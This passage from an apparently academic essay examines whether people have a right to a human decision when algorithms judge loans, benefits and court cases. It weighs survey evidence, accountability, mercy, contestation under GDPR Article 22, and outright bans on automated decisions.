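| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
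| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

On average, having a person decide therefore mattered about as much as avoiding 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. This is a strong preference, but a typical applicant might not accept exactly this trade.

The experiment also tested why people want safeguards. If they wanted an appeal only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%, since three times as many would need it. But the change in its value was within three points, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five as negligible. The option of a human evaluation and the bias audit also met this standard. Human decision-making did not, but there was no evidence that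 people valued it more when errors were common.

Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedures partly for their own sake. This counts against judging human review by error rates alone, as Huq largely does. But the result has other possible explanations. The descriptions left out how often appeals succeeded, and people may not adjust carefully for the difference between 10% and 30%. Participants also chose between systems on a screen, and none had just been turned down for a job by one.

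The descriptions did not specify what the human would do, either. A bank could use "AI suggests, human decides" to describe version B as well as the careful clerk in version C. The participants presumably imagined someone who would read their application. Their preference is evidence that people want such a reader, and a reason to expect employers to advertise human decisions that are not real.

Other studies give a more mixed picture. According to Wang and colleagues, Lavanchy and colleagues found in 2023 that applicants considered fully algorithmic hiring less fair than hiring that involved a human. But Lyons and colleagues found in 2022 that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved, though it mattered far more whether the organisation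 had collected the data for that decision or a third party had assembled it from elsewhere. A credit applicant may therefore resent the use of her data more than the lack of human involvement.

Such feelings are evidence about dignity because disrespect depends partly on what a treatment communicates, and the people who receive it are well placed to notice. One participant in a 2018 British study objected that an automated decision was "reducing a human being to a percentage", which is close to what philosophers mean by treating someone as an object. If thousands of applicants independently make the same complaint, a bank should take it seriously even if its score is accurate.

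But feelings cannot settle whether a decision respected someone's dignity. The applicant in version B may feel well treated because she believes the clerk read her file. In a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues, people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. A bank could exploit this by inviting every refused applicant to a friendly conversation that cannot affect the result. It would probably get better ratings than a bank that openly relies on software and seriously reconsiders a few cases. On the view that dignity requires someone to both listen and answer, the second bank treats its applicants better.

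### What can a human still offer?

A human decision-maker can hear reasons that nobody foresaw. The designers of the credit score may not have considered borrowers in hospital, but a clerk who reads the applicant's letter sees why her illness matters. Huq replies that many rules leave no room for such reasons. If three missed payments legally disqualify an applicant, her illness is irrelevant whoever decides. That is true of some rules, but even then the clerk may find that the bank recorded a payment wrongly or confused the applicant with someone else.

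A better objection is that software can now do some of this too. When Huq wrote, an automated decision was usually a prediction from fixed data, but a current language model can recognise that a hospital letter explains the missed payments. The ability to understand an unexpected reason is therefore no longer a secure basis for insisting that a human decide.

Accountability is a stronger reason to prefer a human decision, since a clerk or manager can lose his job or his good name over a bad refusal and a program cannot. Still, a human does not have to make every decision. A manager could answer for refusals by software if he had the power to change both the refusal and the system. Without that power, he would only take the blame for decisions he could not control.

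Mercy is the hardest of the human contributions to turn into a right. Huq points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it. But people might still be entitled to a judge who is *able* to show it, just as a prisoner with no right to a pardon may ask for one. This argument has some force where the state punishes people. A benefits officer might waive a penalty for a father who missed an appointment because his child was ill, even though the rules allow no exception. A program that waived every fiftieth penalty would do so without regard to anyone's circumstances. But merciful officials also have favourites, and the growing differences between American judges show the risk. Mercy is mostly out of place in lending, since a loan that a borrower cannot repay does not help her.

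### Contesting the decision

A right to contest may protect dignity where a review before the decision fails. The clerk in version B has a score and a pile of files, but no indication of which file to doubt. Once the applicant objects, whoever handles her complaint has to answer a specific question, whether she was in hospital when she missed the payments. The score doesn't include that information, so deferring to it is no longer an easy way to finish the task. She can also judge the reply, because she knows what she asked.

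Letting people contest a decision fits the account of dignity as a standing to be heard, though it does little for those who never object. It makes deference to the machine's score easier to detect and less tempting, but does not eliminate it, because a complaint handler can still restate the score instead of reassessing the case.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl examines the possible purposes of the right in Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to promote human agency instead, with people involved before, after and above the automated decision as well as in it.

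In the loan example, borrowers' groups could have a say beforehand in which data the score may use. The applicant could contest the decision afterwards. A regulator or senior committee overseeing the system could suspend the score if it treated some people unfairly. These measures can address faults that a clerk with one file cannot see. But only contestation gives this particular applicant someone who has to respond to her, so if dignity is owed to each person separately, protecting it has to depend mainly on contestation.

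The verdict is too sweeping. Uber's drivers in Amsterdam used Article 22 to get information about how the company had judged them, and the SCHUFA judgment extended the article to credit scores that companies had kept secret. Both cases show that the article has helped people to challenge automated decisions, which is the kind of agency that Adam-Prassl wants to strengthen. They don't show that a human decision protects dignity, since the claimants mainly wanted to know how a machine had assessed them.

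### Should some decisions be off limits?

Lawmakers could also ban machines from some decisions altogether. To escape the deference dilemma, they would have to ban even advisory use of the machine's output, because a judge who never sees a score cannot defer to it. A rule against solely automated decisions still lets the judge see the score. The French act of 1978 came close to banning advisory use as well, with its stricter rule for courts.

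Such a ban gives up whatever the machine does better. Some harmless defendants might go to prison because the judge had to decide independently, without a risk score that would have kept them out. This loss is easiest to justify where the decision is not mainly a prediction. Past data cannot settle whether someone deserves blame or whether a parent acted reasonably, because these are questions about what people owe one another. Even Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and he thinks that many court decisions have one. He based this on what machine learning could do in 2020, so better machines might change his mind. Someone who believes that people owe it to one another to do the judging themselves, as the French parliamentary committee did in 1977, would keep the ban however good the machines became.

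The case for banning automated decisions is weak for loans. The bank mainly wants to know whether it will be repaid, which statistics can help predict, and an applicant with a good record may get a cheaper loan because of the credit score. The case is stronger when an authority cuts off someone's subsistence benefit as a penalty, because it has to decide whether she is at fault and she cannot get that support elsewhere.
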